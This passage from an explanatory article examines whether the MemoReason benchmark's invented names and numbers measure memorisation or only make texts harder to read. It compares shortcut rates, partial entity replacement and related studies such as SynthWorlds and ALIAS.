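An appendix does address part of the objection. Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names in the texts and changed only the numbers and dates, so the names could still prompt a model to recall the original facts. They compared four models on the variant reasoning questions:

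| Model | Shortcut rate, everything invented | Shortcut rate, real names kept |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.53% | 3.03% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.98% | 1.95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.33% | 3.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.01% | 2.84% |

The rate rose in all four models but stayed low, which is fairly good evidence that they seldom replace a number in the text with one they remember. Similarly, in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage over their memory at least 94% of the time. The prompt in MemoReason also forbids outside knowledge.

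The test probably understates recall, though. If the answer to a question is a name, keeping the real names leaves the original answer correct, so a wrong answer can never match it. Any such questions left in would lower the average. The test also still counts only wrong answers about altered texts, so it can't measure how often memory supplies a right answer when the text is unaltered.

Another appendix reports the correlation between the gap and how often a text's names occur in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data. If memory caused the gap, texts with more common names might be expected to have larger gaps. The correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. This is slight evidence against memory as the cause, but the subjects were all famous, and how often a name occurs is a crude measure of what a model knows about it.

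### Replacing some of the entities

In a partly invented text, real and invented facts appear side by side. The office table might keep Japan but change its capital to Torrim. Tighidet and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the entities and tested seven models. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards half, reached its lowest point between 50% and 80%, and then recovered slightly in six of the models. Claude scored 95.67% on the real texts, 91.88% with 80% of the entities replaced, and 92.30% with all of them replaced.

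Their explanation is that a half-changed text contradicts what a model has learned about the remaining names, whereas a fully invented one doesn't. ContraTable creates the same kind of conflict, so it makes sense that partial replacement would be harder. But the recoveries were all smaller than one point, and the researchers say they haven't shown them to be statistically significant. If the dip is real, contradictions add little to the loss that full replacement causes alone.

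### Are invented names harder to read?

Perhaps the models did worse because "Tarvien Molquesp" is harder to process than "Charles de Gaulle". Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an invented name may break into several rare pieces. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that typos break words up in this way and can greatly reduce accuracy. When they swapped two letters in a tenth of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's score on a set of maths problems fell from 84.5% to 56.9%. They didn't test invented names, and a misspelled verb may reduce accuracy more than an invented surname does.

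A name can also help a model in ways unrelated to specific facts. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) distinguishes what a model has learned about an entity from clues in the name, such as its appearance in similar training examples. Renaming can remove both. In Yan, Xiao and colleagues' *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021), older reading-comprehension models also did worse after renaming, with replacements that ranged from common names to arbitrary strings.

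*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that invented names are not always harder. The researchers built two matching collections of documents, one with real names and one with invented ones, and asked questions that require facts from several documents. Without any documents, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 21.6 on the real questions and 0.2 on the invented ones, so the invented names did block recall. When the models received all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, they scored higher with the invented names than with the real ones (90.1 compared with 88.1 for GPT-5-mini, and 76.7 compared with 66.4 for GPT-OSS 20B). The researchers think that real names distract models by bringing up remembered facts.

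GPT-OSS 20B lost 7 points on MemoReason's variant reasoning questions, so the two benchmarks give different results for the same model. The names may be one reason. Gu and colleagues use names such as "Caleb Ardent" and "Metrovale", which consist of familiar parts. MemoReason's instructions forbid ordinary first names and surnames and call for names nobody has used before. Repeating MemoReason with names like "Caleb Ardent" would show how much the choice of names matters.

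Renaming fictional characters has had mixed effects too. In *STAGE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about 151 screenplays, pseudonyms slightly lowered the scores of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of the drops was clearly different from zero. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of whether models recognise mock politeness, new character names lowered the scores of four models by 3.5 to 9.7 points, while a model trained for the task kept its accuracy.

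In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on the 400 invariant questions after replacing only the names or only the numbers and dates. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when the names changed and had no clear loss when the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the reverse pattern, losing 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. The strange spelling of the new names might explain OLMo's loss, but it can't explain Qwen's, because a changed year is as easy to read as the original.

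To measure the effect of new names separately, researchers can rename material that a model has never seen. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *ALIAS*, using formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of how a software system should behave. They split 111 tasks into two halves and trained one copy of a model on each half, so every task was new to one copy, at least in this extra training. Renaming everything in the new tasks still lowered the score by 4.9 points for a Qwen model and 1.3 points for a Gemma model. The new names were random strings, which are probably harder for a model to handle than MemoReason's pronounceable names.

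For MemoReason, the equivalent would be to write questions about events after a model's training cutoff and replace the names and numbers under the same rules. If the replacements lowered scores by 3 points on those texts and by 8 on the famous ones, the 5-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity had helped.
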